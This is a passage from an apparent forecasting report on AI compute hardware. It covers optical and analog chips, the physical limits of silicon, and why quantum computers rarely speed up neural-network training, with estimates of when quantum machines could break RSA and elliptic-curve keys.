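Optics could save more energy inside the package. Columbia researchers built an optical link between chips that uses 0.12 picojoules per bit, according to Lightwave Research Group's *Columbia Engineering Highlights Our New Nature Photonics Paper* (2025), while Ho and colleagues put electrical links at 1 to 10. Such parts are hard to combine at scale. Yi and Wilkerson (2026), in *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics*, warn that heat from the processor disturbs lasers and optical filters, and that a fault in one link may force an operator to replace the whole package. Manufacturing losses also multiply, so if a package contains five parts and each survives assembly 95% of the time, only 77% of packages work. Nvidia's head of networking still prefers copper wherever it will reach, including inside the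 rack, according to UDN's *研發走向量產！輝達結盟台積電布局CPO交換器 下半年產能點火*.

Using light for the arithmetic itself is a more distant prospect. Optical switches can be extremely fast, but the channels that guide light have to be hundreds of nanometres wide, so a chip can hold far fewer optical switches than transistors.

### Computing in memory, analog chips and spikes

Another way round the memory wall is to put small processors on the memory chips. Ma and Patterson estimate that this gives 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt. Samsung and SK Hynix have made such chips, but programmers must divide a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to communicate, which is hard with a large language model. Logic made with a process meant for memory also runs slowly. Ma and Patterson therefore favour putting processors and memory on separate chips placed very close together, which gives 2 to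 5 times the usual bandwidth per watt and allows pieces about a thousand times as large.

Analog designs go further by multiplying inside the memory itself. A memory cell can store a parameter as a conductance. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. This multiplying and adding is the main operation in a neural network, and the parameters never move. But noise and small differences between cells introduce errors, and converting the results back into digital form takes energy. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) proposes fixed optical or semiconductor materials whose physical behaviour would perform most of a network's calculation. Changing the model would require making a new object.

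Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's neurons, which exchange brief spikes and use little energy between spikes. They save the most energy when few neurons are active. Transformers mostly multiply large, dense grids of numbers, so a neuromorphic chip probably needs a different kind of model to save much energy. This is another example of the hardware lottery, and it makes such chips a poor bet for a forecaster who assumes that transformers will last.

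### The physical limits

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules for each 16-bit operation, enough to erase roughly 240 million bits at Landauer's limit.

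Ordinary silicon will stop improving long before it closes that gap. Ho and colleagues estimated its limit by adding up the energy an operation uses to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. Switching a transistor reliably takes about 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum, and even a very simple 4-bit operation involves between 30 and 3,000 switches. The team gave similar ranges for the length, voltage and capacitance of the wires, then drew random values from all the ranges. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency after adjusting for the length of the numbers.

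The remaining gain could plausibly be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold, because the estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five either way. GPU energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years. If that continued from the H100's release in 2022, ordinary silicon would reach the central estimate of the limit around 2043, with a likely range of 2037 to 2049. The calculation leaves out the energy used to read from separate memory, so real chips will stop improving earlier unless engineers move memory much closer to the logic.

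Reversible computing is the only known way past Landauer's limit, according to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016). An ordinary AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so it destroys information and must release heat. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs. It also moves electric charge gradually, which lets it recover most of the energy that present chips lose each time a transistor switches.

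Moving charge gradually makes each circuit slower, so the owner has to buy more chips for the same work. At today's prices, the extra chips would cost more than the electricity saved. Ho and colleagues calculated that a $30,000 H100 uses only about $3,000 of electricity in five years. They also judged that reversible designs would require engineers to rework chips substantially, and left them out of the estimate.

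Electricity will matter more as chips get cheaper. If the hardware cost of a calculation keeps falling by a factor of 1.49 a year, as it has recently, and energy efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, electricity will cost more than hardware from around 2039. After that, cheaper manufacturing alone could at most halve the total cost of a calculation.

### Whether AI can speed up chip progress

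AI already helps design chips. Genewein and colleagues mention circuit improvements that an AI system found for production chips, but do not say how much the changes improved performance. In *From LLM to Silicon* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to search for a chip design to run Llama 3.1 8B. They estimate that the chip would produce about 30,000 tokens a second on 51 watts, eight to nine times as many tokens per watt as the HC1. Nobody has made the chip, and the researchers say they need much more detailed checks before making competitive claims. They attribute most of its advantage over GPUs to storing the model on the chip, which Taalas's engineers had already done.

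The research equation from the previous section shows why AI could still matter a great deal. If research effort keeps growing at its historical 6.8% a year, price-performance improves 54-fold in a decade. If AI doubled the effort at the start of the decade and growth then continued at the same rate, the improvement would be about 570-fold.

That result treats all research as thinking, which AI can multiply easily. Much chip research consists of making test wafers, measuring them and adjusting machines. If physical work had two-thirds of the weight and thinking one-third, doubling the thinking would raise effective effort by only 26%, and the gain would be about 110-fold. The weights are illustrative, but it is fairly certain that including physical work lowers the estimate. A better design also needs a factory that can make it, and a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years to build.

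AI should therefore speed up design and software for existing processes first, and new manufacturing methods later. Taalas developed the HC1 with 24 people and $30 million, so cheap design could make specialised chips much more common. Robots that run experiments could eventually ease the physical constraint too. Even then, faster research on ordinary silicon would mean reaching its limit sooner, without raising that limit.

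### What to assume after 2035

A forecaster can reasonably assume that the amount of computation a dollar buys, counting the cost of electricity, will grow by a factor of between 1.03 and 1.35 a year from 2035 to 2045.

| Case | Growth per year | Gain, 2035–2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.03× | 1.3× |
| Middle | 1.2× | 6× |
| High | 1.35× | 20× |

The low case is the rate at which ordinary processors improved after 2015. It would apply if shorter number formats stopped yielding gains, transistors and HBM kept getting more expensive, and chip research budgets stopped growing with AI spending.

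The high case continues recent trends in price and energy efficiency until silicon reaches Ho and colleagues' central estimate of its limit. Electricity becomes the larger cost over this decade, so the gain is 20-fold rather than the 54-fold implied by the price trend alone. In a faster path, rated moderately likely in Asterisk, three-dimensional designs raise the speed of a chip by five orders of magnitude between 2022 and 2040. The gain per dollar would be smaller, because taller chips cost more to make and run.

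The middle case is close to the rate for GPUs after 2015. It could happen even if conventional improvement stopped, as long as stacked memory, specialised chips and better links together brought a tenfold gain that took about thirteen years to spread. Each of these is largely a one-time gain, so none supports another forty years of steady growth. Analog or reversible machines could exceed the high case, but they are too immature to include in a central estimate. The next section covers quantum computers.

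The high case ends the decade with about fifteen times as much calculation per dollar as the low case. If spending stays flat, that difference equals about two and a half years of algorithmic progress at 3× a year, or nearly six years at Gundlach's rate of 1.6×. Both figures assume that algorithms can keep improving without more compute.

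## Why quantum speed-ups rarely reach neural-network training

The chip forecasts above do not include quantum computers, which can solve certain problems in far fewer steps than any ordinary computer. On present evidence, training a neural network is not one of those problems. Quantum steps are slow and expensive, and moving data into and out of the machine can take longer than the calculation itself.

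### Qubits and error correction

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a superposition of both, described by two numbers called amplitudes. Two qubits have four amplitudes, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11. In general, n qubits have 2ⁿ amplitudes, so 50 qubits have about 10¹⁵. One operation on a single qubit can change all of these amplitudes at once.

Getting an answer out of a quantum computer is difficult because measuring the qubits gives one random string of 0s and 1s and destroys the superposition. The chance of getting a particular string is the square of the size of its amplitude. A quantum computer therefore cannot try every answer at once and report the best. Because amplitudes can be negative, an algorithm can make those of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up, but only for some problems.

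On current machines, between 0.1% and 1% of operations on two physical qubits also go wrong, while a useful calculation may need billions of operations in a row. Engineers plan to handle this with error correction, which stores one logical qubit across many physical qubits. The machine repeatedly compares neighbouring qubits to locate errors without measuring the stored value.

The leading method for superconducting qubits is the surface code. Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, estimate its cost with this formula:

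physical qubits per logical qubit ≈ (4 × log(√10 × p / q) / log(0.01 / p) + 1)²

This method of error correction works only if the error rate of the physical qubits is below about 1%. If that rate is 0.1% and the target error rate for the logical qubit is 10⁻¹⁸, each logical qubit takes about 4,000 physical ones. If the physical error rate falls to 0.01%, it takes about 900. Error correction also takes time. At 4,000 physical qubits per logical one, a standard three-qubit operation takes about 176 rounds of error checking.

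Experimenters have already made logical qubits from trapped ions, neutral atoms and superconducting circuits, according to *Quantum Deep Learning* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The next section covers when machines with enough of them may arrive.

### Where large speed-ups come from

In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers. Its core step finds the period of a repeating sequence, which is the number of terms before it starts again. Because the terms repeat exactly, the amplitudes that fit the true period reinforce each other and the rest cancel. A classical computer that can only look up terms of the sequence needs exponentially more look-ups. With an exponential speed-up, each extra digit multiplies the classical work but adds only a little to the quantum work.

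Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm finds an item in an unordered list of N items in about √N steps, while a classical computer needs about N. For a million items, that is roughly a thousand steps instead of a million. Researchers proved soon afterwards that no quantum algorithm can improve on this quadratic speed-up for this problem, because an unordered list has no pattern to exploit.

A looser version of this limit applies to every yes-or-no problem that accepts all possible inputs. Microsoft's *Quantum speedups for unstructured problems* describes a 1998 proof that, on such problems, a classical algorithm needs at most about the sixth power of the number of look-ups a quantum algorithm needs. Researchers later found a problem with a fourth-power gap. An exponential speed-up on a yes-or-no question therefore needs a promise about the input, such as a guarantee that the sequence repeats.

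The case for this principle became stronger in November 2026, when Turturean used a system of AI models to prove a conjecture about how much structure quantum algorithms need and checked the proof in Lean (*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, 2026). *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) presents a different proof.

If a quantum algorithm answers a yes-or-no question after T look-ups, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. The conjecture is that any such polynomial, unless it is nearly constant, has at least one bit that substantially influences its value. If this is true, a classical algorithm can look up that bit, substitute its value into the polynomial, and repeat until the remaining bits hardly matter. On almost all inputs, it then closely estimates the quantum algorithm's chance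 of answering yes, using a number of look-ups that is at most a fixed power of T.

This rules out exponential savings in look-ups on unstructured yes-or-no problems, but still allows savings much larger than Grover's. Turturean's bound on the classical look-ups is (4T)⁸ / (ε¹⁴ δ⁸), where ε is the allowed error and δ is the share of inputs on which the estimate may fail. With T = 10 and ε and δ both at 10%, the bound is about 7 × 10³⁴. The number of look-ups actually needed may be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

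The result also doesn't extend to search problems, where the answer is an object rather than a yes or no. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, cite a known search problem on random data that a quantum computer solves with exponentially fewer look-ups than a classical computer.

The theorem does not directly limit quantum training, because training is a search for good parameters and because text and images are far from random. But it does mean that anyone who expects an exponential speed-up on a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether a picture shows a cat, has to identify the structure that a quantum algorithm would use. Nobody has yet shown that ordinary text or images contain such structure.

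### How large a problem has to be

A quantum algorithm with fewer steps than a classical one can still finish later if each step takes longer. It finishes sooner only above a certain problem size, called the crossover point. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for the same time and money, a superconducting quantum computer does about 10¹³ times fewer operations than an H100 GPU. Its gates are about a thousand times slower than a GPU's arithmetic, error correction slows them by another factor of a hundred, and a dollar buys about 10⁸ times more parallel operations on the GPU.

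For Grover search, the two machines take equally long when

10¹³ × √N = N, so √N = 10¹³ and N = 10²⁶

At the prices assumed in this estimate, searching a list of that size would cost about $100 million on either a quantum or an ordinary computer, and one quantum processor would need about three years. Adding quantum processors helps less than adding ordinary ones. If a hundred quantum processors each search a hundredth of the list, the search finishes ten times sooner but costs ten times as much.

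In AI, an obvious use for Grover search is choosing hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that developers fix before training. Each item searched is a complete training run. Gundlach and colleagues put the crossover at 10²⁴ runs, while the largest such search they knew of had several hundred. The algorithm also fails if the same settings give different results each time, as they do when training involves randomness.

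The price comparison is the weakest part of the estimate because it uses cloud rates for small early machines. The crossover depends on the square of the slowdown, so if quantum operations became a thousand times cheaper, it would fall a millionfold, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁰. Even then, a quantum computer would have to carry out ten billion training runs, the square root of 10²⁰, to finish the search.

The next table applies the same 10¹³ slowdown to other tasks in the survey by Gundlach and colleagues. It sets the two step counts equal and ignores constant factors.

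| Task | Classical steps | Quantum steps | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching N items | N | √N | 10²⁶ items |
| Multiplying two dense N × N matrices | N³ | N² | 10¹³ rows |
| Attention over N tokens, if each attends to very few others | N² | N^1.5 | 10²⁶ tokens |
| Clustering N data points | N | log N | about 5 × 10¹⁴ points |

Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, but the matrices in Meta's largest Llama 3 model are only about 16,000 wide. They would need to be roughly 600 million times wider before a quantum computer became faster. Gundlach and colleagues varied their assumptions about hardware trends one at a time, and the quantum computer almost never gained an advantage on dense matrices before 2050. The exceptions depended mainly on quantum gates getting faster much sooner than recent trends suggest. Attention is just as far from a quantum speed-up, since the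 longest texts that current models handle are around a million tokens.

Clustering, which groups similar items, looks much more promising. Developers use it to remove duplicates and choose training data, and good selection can greatly improve training. Text datasets now contain around 10¹³ tokens and will pass the crossover in about six years if they double every year. But the quantum method works only on data that falls into clear groups, and it needs a kind of memory that does not yet exist at a useful size.

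### Following one training job

In 2024 Junyu Liu and co-workers proposed a way to run a whole training job on a quantum computer, in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of parameters. Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues estimated how long the method would take in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (2026). The method is easiest to follow for a small network with a million parameters, trained for 100 steps.

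At each training step, the change in the parameters depends on their current values in a complicated way. Liu's method approximates this change with a polynomial, then treats every product of two or three parameters as a separate variable. Each step becomes a set of linear equations, and the 100 steps together form one system, Mx = b, with about 10²⁰ unknowns. Even storing the solution would be hard on ordinary computers, but 67 qubits have enough amplitudes to represent it.

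The quantum computer then needs access to M and b. Many quantum algorithms assume a quantum random-access memory (QRAM), which can return the contents of many addresses in superposition for a single request. In the leading design, a request activates only a few gates, but a memory of N items contains about N gates. Correcting errors in all those gates takes work proportional to N, which cancels the gain.

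Without error correction, the gates must be extremely accurate, and increasingly so as an algorithm makes more requests. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this may limit some algorithms to about 2⁴⁰ (10¹²) items, well below the clustering crossover in the table. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, add that the ordinary processors needed to run a QRAM could often solve the original problem themselves.

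Liu's method avoids QRAM for the starting parameters by assuming that nearly all of them are zero, but the work of building M is harder to avoid. The entries of M come from the gradient, which shows how the error changes with each parameter, and an ordinary computer has to calculate the gradient for all million parameters before the quantum computer can start.

The Harrow–Hassidim–Lloyd algorithm (HHL), published in 2009, then solves the equations. It splits b into special directions that M only stretches or shrinks, estimates the stretch in each direction, and divides by it. The result is a quantum state whose amplitudes are proportional to the solution x. For a system with N unknowns, the running time grows roughly as

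log N × s² × κ² / ε

Here s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of the matrix, and ε is the allowed error. The condition number κ is the ratio of the most to the least that the matrix stretches any direction. A comparable classical method takes time proportional to N, so HHL's logarithmic dependence on N makes it exponentially faster, as long as s and κ stay small.

In a dense network, every parameter's update can depend on every other parameter, which makes s far too large. Liu's method therefore requires a network with most of its connections removed. For 100 training steps, κ is at most 202, but only if the error surface curves upwards in every direction, so that small disturbances die out. Wolf and colleagues call this an unnatural requirement for typical neural networks.

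The last step is reading out the trained parameters. A measurement of 67 qubits yields only 67 bits and destroys the state, so the whole calculation has to run again for the next measurement. Reading every parameter takes a number of runs at least proportional to how many there are, which cancels the advantage of the logarithm. Liu's method reads only the r parameters that matter most, which takes about

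r × ln r + r³ / ε²

runs. Reading just 100 parameters to 1% accuracy takes about ten billion.

### What the whole job costs

Wolf and colleagues compared the quantum method with ordinary computing three times, each time including more of the real task. The results below assume that 100 parameters matter.

| What the comparison includes | Crossover in parameters | Crossover in time |
|---|---|---|
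| The equation solver alone | about 10³ | about 10⁹ seconds (30 years) |
| The solver with loading and readout | about 10⁶ | about 10¹⁹ seconds |
| The whole training job, against ordinary training | about 10²¹ | over 10²⁰ seconds |

For the full pipeline, the estimated crossover is above 10²⁰ parameters and 10¹⁹ seconds. That time is more than twenty times the age of the universe, and the model would be over 100 million times the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has about 685 billion parameters. The estimate assumes that a fixed 100 parameters matter. If a tenth of the parameters matter instead, there is no crossover once the comparison includes readout.

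The last row is so much worse because it compares the quantum method with ordinary training. The first two rows compare HHL with an ordinary computer solving the same 10²⁰-scale system of equations, which nobody would do in practice. Ordinary training never builds that system. It calculates a gradient at each of the 100 steps, while the quantum method calculates one gradient for all 100. The time each takes grows in proportion to the size of the network, so the quantum method could be at most about 100 times faster, however large the network.

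Wolf and colleagues describe their cost model as conservative because it uses an older solver. The newer solver that Liu's team had in mind needs far fewer steps, but nobody has published a detailed estimate of its cost on error-corrected hardware. If its constant factors were similar, it would reduce the work about 400,000-fold, cutting the quantum job to about seven million years and the crossover to around 2 × 10¹⁵ parameters.

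Several other assumptions favour the quantum computer. Wolf and colleagues allow only 10 nanoseconds for each resource-intensive logical operation, leave out the preparation of the special states these operations consume, and do not count failed runs. They also compare the quantum computer with an ordinary processor doing a billion operations a second, about a millionth of the speed of an H100. Comparing it with one H100 would raise the crossover about a millionfold, which more than cancels the gain from the better solver.

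Running the ten billion repetitions on separate quantum computers would save a lot of time, but with the solver that Wolf and colleagues assessed, a single run takes about three centuries at the crossover. Ordinary training also splits well across thousands of GPUs, so parallelism would not obviously favour quantum computers.

Better algorithms could change this. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers have cut the computation needed for quantum chemistry by many orders of magnitude, and they expect faster progress once people can test algorithms on error-corrected machines. But training needs improvements in loading, solving and readout together, and the computation needed for the gradient would remain. A forecaster can reasonably leave quantum training out of the compute trend to 2040 and allow a small separate chance for a breakthrough.

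### When classical algorithms catch up

Some quantum speed-ups shrank because someone found a better classical algorithm. The best-known case is recommendation, which means predicting which products or films a customer will like from a huge table of past choices. An early quantum algorithm for this seemed exponentially faster than any classical one, but it assumed the table was stored in a form that made it easy to load as amplitudes.

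In 2019 Ewin Tang showed that an ordinary computer can use the same kind of storage to pick entries at random, choosing larger ones more often. A small sample is enough to approximate the answer if the table has low rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns, such as a taste for comedies, explain most of it. Researchers soon extended this approach, called dequantisation, to other tasks in linear algebra.

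Kerenidis, who co-wrote the original quantum recommendation algorithm, points out in *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) that Tang's work reduced the speed-up from exponential to polynomial but did not remove it. The remaining gap can be large. The new classical algorithms also seem slower in practice than standard ones that work on the whole table, so they matter mostly as a limit on the possible quantum speed-up. But a polynomial speed-up still has to overcome the 10¹³ slowdown, which is why losing the exponential one matters so much.

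Tang's dequantisation method does not work on every matrix. If the rank grows as a power of the matrix's size, HHL can keep its exponential advantage. The rank of the matrix in the training job above grows this way, since the matrix has a one in every position along its diagonal. Dequantisation therefore does not apply to that job, but loading, readout and the gradient still prevent HHL from speeding it up.

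Another approach replaces the neural network with a quantum circuit and trains the adjustable settings of its gates. This avoids HHL and QRAM because the circuit handles one example at a time. But in a large circuit without special structure, the gradients are usually too close to zero to guide training, a problem known as a barren plateau. Adding structure can fix this, though it often makes the circuit easy to simulate on an ordinary computer.

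*Prospects for quantum advantage in machine learning from the representability of functions* (Masot-Llima, Gil-Fuster and colleagues, 2025) explains that a classical model can sometimes replace a quantum circuit without simulating it. The circuit's outputs may all belong to a family of functions that an ordinary computer can calculate, even if nobody can efficiently work out which function a given set of gate settings produces. A developer can then skip the circuit and fit a function from that family directly to the training data.

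Quantum circuits also need many runs to compute gradients. The standard method runs a circuit with two different settings for each adjustable parameter, so a circuit with as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3 would need over a trillion different runs for one training step, each repeated many times to average out measurement randomness. In an ordinary network, finding the gradient for all the parameters takes about three times as much computation as producing an output.

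Kerenidis proposes a circuit design that avoids barren plateaus, is hard to simulate and needs fewer runs. The number of particles sets how hard the circuit is to simulate. With 1,000 qubits and 100 particles, the design would need 400,000 different circuits per step instead of four million. Kerenidis accepts that this does not show that the resulting functions are useful, which only tests on real hardware and real tasks can show.

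### Where quantum computers do have an advantage

The strongest result in favor of quantum machine learning comes from Zhao and colleagues, who proved in April 2026 that a small quantum computer can do some kinds of machine learning on ordinary data with exponentially less memory than any classical computer. The proof doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard.

Quantum oracle sketching replaces QRAM with a stream of random samples from the data. For each sample, the machine slightly changes the phase of one amplitude (the phase determines whether amplitudes reinforce or cancel), then discards the sample. After enough samples, the changes add up to approximately the operation a QRAM would have supplied. An algorithm that needs Q such operations on N items, with total error ε, uses about N × Q² / ε samples.

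To solve certain linear equations with N unknowns, a quantum computer needs a number of qubits that grows only as a power of log N. A classical computer that sees about the same number of samples fails even with memory of N^0.99. Similar proofs cover a simple classification method and a method for finding a dataset's main pattern of variation. In simulations on film reviews and genetic data, Zhao and colleagues estimated that fewer than 60 logical qubits could replace 10,000 to a million times as many stored numbers.

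This advantage is in memory, which seldom limits AI training on text. A dataset of 10¹³ tokens fits on a few large hard disks. The quantum computer still has to process about N samples, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer with enough memory takes a comparable time and may be faster in practice. The method is more promising for experiments that produce data faster than anyone can store it, such as those at particle colliders. The tasks in the proofs are also much simpler than training a deep network, and Kerenidis groups them with methods that predate deep learning.

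Markidis (2026) examined the method's hardware requirements in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*. The qubits must hold their state while the whole stream of samples arrives, and the machine must accept new data in the middle of a calculation. But current quantum computers mostly run jobs prepared in advance.

Markidis therefore tested a version that processes the samples beforehand, which gives up the proven memory advantage. In an ideal simulation, it matched related DNA sequences correctly 99% of the time, using about half as many samples as there were fragments in the dataset. But the circuits were very long. One with only nine qubits and 1,024 samples needed about 398,000 two-qubit gates, so an error rate of 0.1% per gate would cause about 400 errors in a single run.

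Data that is already quantum avoids the loading problem. In 2022 Hsin-Yuan Huang and others showed that a quantum computer can learn some properties of a physical system from exponentially fewer experiments when it receives the quantum states directly instead of a record of measurements. Gundlach and colleagues think this advantage may be limited to fields such as physics and chemistry, because text and photographs reach a computer as ordinary bits.

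## When useful quantum computers may arrive and what else they could change

Even if quantum computers never train a neural network, they could still affect AI, for example by helping chemists find better materials for chips. To do that, they would have to run hundreds of millions of operations without a mistake, while the best machines of late 2026 can run thousands.

### The machines of late 2026

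Quantinuum's Helios, which has 98 barium-ion qubits, holds the record for storing quantum information. In October 2026 the company combined 37 physical qubits into one logical qubit, which failed about five times per million rounds of error checking. Google's Willow, a superconducting chip with 105 qubits, failed 772 times per million rounds in comparable tests, according to Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*.

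Quantinuum (2026) found that errors fell about twelvefold each time it enlarged the logical qubit, from 7 physical qubits to 19 and then to 37. If that pattern continued, a logical qubit made from about 400 physical ones would fail less than once in 10¹³ rounds. *Quantum computers will not be that different* (2026) gives this as the error rate needed to break a 2,048-bit RSA key, a standard form of encryption, with about 1,330 logical qubits. That would take roughly 530,000 physical qubits in total.

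The record applies only to storage. Helios made about seven errors per 100,000 simple operations between two logical qubits, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026). Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech, who was not involved in the work, told New Scientist that it is not yet clear whether error rates will stay as low in more complex operations.

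In a larger demonstration in July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago ran 2,415 two-qubit operations on 70 logical qubits, with error rates ten times lower than those of the physical qubits (IBM, 2026). The run took 15 minutes, and IBM says leading classical methods would take infeasibly long. The researchers designed the task as a benchmark that would be hard for ordinary computers and possible to verify.

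Quantum computers also differ in speed. A superconducting chip can complete a round of error checking in about a microsecond, while ions and neutral atoms are 100 to 1,000 times slower. Neutral atoms are easier to collect in large numbers. Experimenters have trapped 6,100 of them in one array, but did not use them to calculate anything. The largest error-corrected calculations on atoms have used about 500, including the 448-atom system described in Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025).

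### Promises for 2029

IBM promises to deliver Starling, a machine with 200 logical qubits that can run 100 million gates, by 2029. Quantinuum expects its Apollo machine to be available by then. The US Energy Department wants machines with at least 100 logical qubits in 2028 and has planned up to $215 million in prizes. Nearly all of that money depends on future votes in Congress, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE names 8 problems to judge fault-tolerant quantum systems*.

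Earlier roadmaps have a mixed record. In early 2024 the startup QuEra said it would launch a machine with 10 logical qubits that year and one with 10,000 physical qubits in 2026, according to Live Science's *World's 1st fault-tolerant quantum computer launching this year* (2024). In August 2026 S&P Global (2026) still listed QuEra among the companies competing to reach early logical-qubit milestones.

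IBM has kept closer to its schedule. Its roadmap for 2026 included the first examples of quantum advantage, a processor that runs 7,500 gates, and a module that joins logical processing to quantum memory. IBM says it has achieved quantum advantage. By August the processor was running 5,000 gates, and IBM still planned to reach 7,500 and deliver the module before the end of the year. Google still aims to build a useful, error-corrected machine by 2029, a target that was already in its 2020 roadmap, according to The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Computing Roadmaps* (2025).

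The promised machines could therefore plausibly arrive around 2030 or somewhat later. They would still be too small to break today's encryption. IBM does not expect to reach 2,000 logical qubits and a billion operations until after 2033, according to Brookings' *What to do while pursuing the promise of quantum computing*.

### Code-breaking as a yardstick

Code-breaking gives the clearest measure of progress because for decades researchers have estimated the resources needed for the same task. Shor's algorithm would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer method with shorter keys that protects Bitcoin and much web traffic. The algorithm's running time depends mostly on the number of Toffoli gates, three-qubit operations that flip one qubit if the other two are both 1.

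For several years, the standard estimate for breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key was 20 million physical qubits running for eight hours. In May 2025, Craig Gidney of Google lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, with a runtime of less than a week, according to Jacobs's *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*. Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* attributes the reduction mainly to approximate arithmetic that needs fewer logical qubits, denser storage for idle qubits, and a more efficient way to prepare the special states that Toffoli gates consume.

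Both estimates assume the same kind of hardware, so the whole twentyfold reduction came from better methods. If the largest machines doubled in size every year, the reduction would bring the date of a successful attack forward by a little over four years. A forecast based only on the growth in machine size would not have included this change.

In 2026 the estimates for elliptic-curve keys fell too. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, calculated that a superconducting machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit key. They designed one version of the attack that uses 1,200 logical qubits and up to 90 million Toffoli gates, and another that uses 1,450 logical qubits and up to 70 million. At about 15 microseconds per gate, the two versions would take 23 and 18 minutes.

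Other estimates are much lower because they assume different hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumes atoms that can be moved around, which allows error-correcting codes that need only about three physical qubits for each logical qubit. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) assumes superconducting qubits designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of error.

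| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA, 2,048 bits | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA, 2,048 bits | under 1 million | under a week |
| Cain and colleagues | RSA, 2,048 bits | about 102,000 atoms | 97 days |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | RSA, 2,048 bits | 22,593, or about 45,000 in a less favourable case | 3.14 days in the favourable case |
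| Babbush and colleagues | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes |
| Cain and colleagues | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | about 26,000 atoms | about 10 days |

The designs that need the fewest qubits will not necessarily be built first. Babbush and colleagues argue that a device with demanding connections between distant qubits may be harder to build with low error rates than a larger, simpler one. Cain and colleagues assume that an error-checking cycle takes one millisecond, but in a recent experiment on a smaller system it took several.

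Expert forecasts vary widely. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecast that a quantum computer will break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key between 2027 and 2033. The early end looks very unlikely, since the attack needs about six times as many logical qubits as IBM promises for 2029. In January 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang put useful quantum computers at least 15 to 20 years away. The Brookings article defended this, partly because code-breaking would mean scaling up Google's chip more than a thousandfold. Scaling up is still an engineering problem, but the required scale has fallen since then. On this evidence, the mid-2030s are a reasonable central guess for a code-breaking machine.

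### How AI lowered the estimates

When Google published its elliptic-curve estimate in March 2026, it withheld the circuit but released a program for testing other circuits. Eigen Labs turned the program into a public contest, ECDSA.Fail, which scored circuits by multiplying their logical qubits by their Toffoli gates. More than 100 people, most without a background in quantum computing, used AI coding agents to search for improvements. In two months they cut the score for one key step of the attack from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion, about half Google's figure, though Long and colleagues caution that the two teams counted resources differently.

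RSA followed in November, when Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, used a language model to redesign Gidney's circuit and cut the count from 6.4 billion Toffoli gates to just under a billion. The new circuit needs more memory, 2,433 logical qubits instead of 1,435. Similarly, one of eight routines that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 redesigned used about a seventeenth as many resource-intensive gates as an earlier design, but 12% more qubits. According to Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready*, that earlier design was an extreme case, chosen to use as few qubits as possible.

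AI does well here because an ordinary computer can check the answers. Khattar, Rubin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* that the arithmetic inside Shor's algorithm uses only steps that a classical program can follow one input at a time. An agent can therefore propose a circuit, test it on thousands of random inputs and try again within minutes. For a general quantum circuit, such checks become intractable above roughly 40 qubits. Google has opened a contest for circuits used in chemistry and fusion simulation, where the steps that use the most resources have the same structure.

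AI has helped less with the machines themselves so far. Quantinuum uses AI to decode error signals, and QuEra says Claude wrote software that restores a failed laser within seconds (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls*). Using fewer gates mainly shortens the calculation. Engineers still have to build and control hundreds of thousands of qubits, or tens of thousands of unusually good ones, which requires physical experiments.

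### From quantum computers back to AI

Chemistry is the most direct of the indirect ways quantum computers could affect AI. A quantum computer could calculate how electrons behave in compounds where they interact too strongly for ordinary methods, which could help chemists choose materials for transistors, memory or batteries. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Genesis Priority Applications*, notes that the Energy Department has named eight scientific problems for early machines but published no benchmarks for them, so it is unclear what would count as success.

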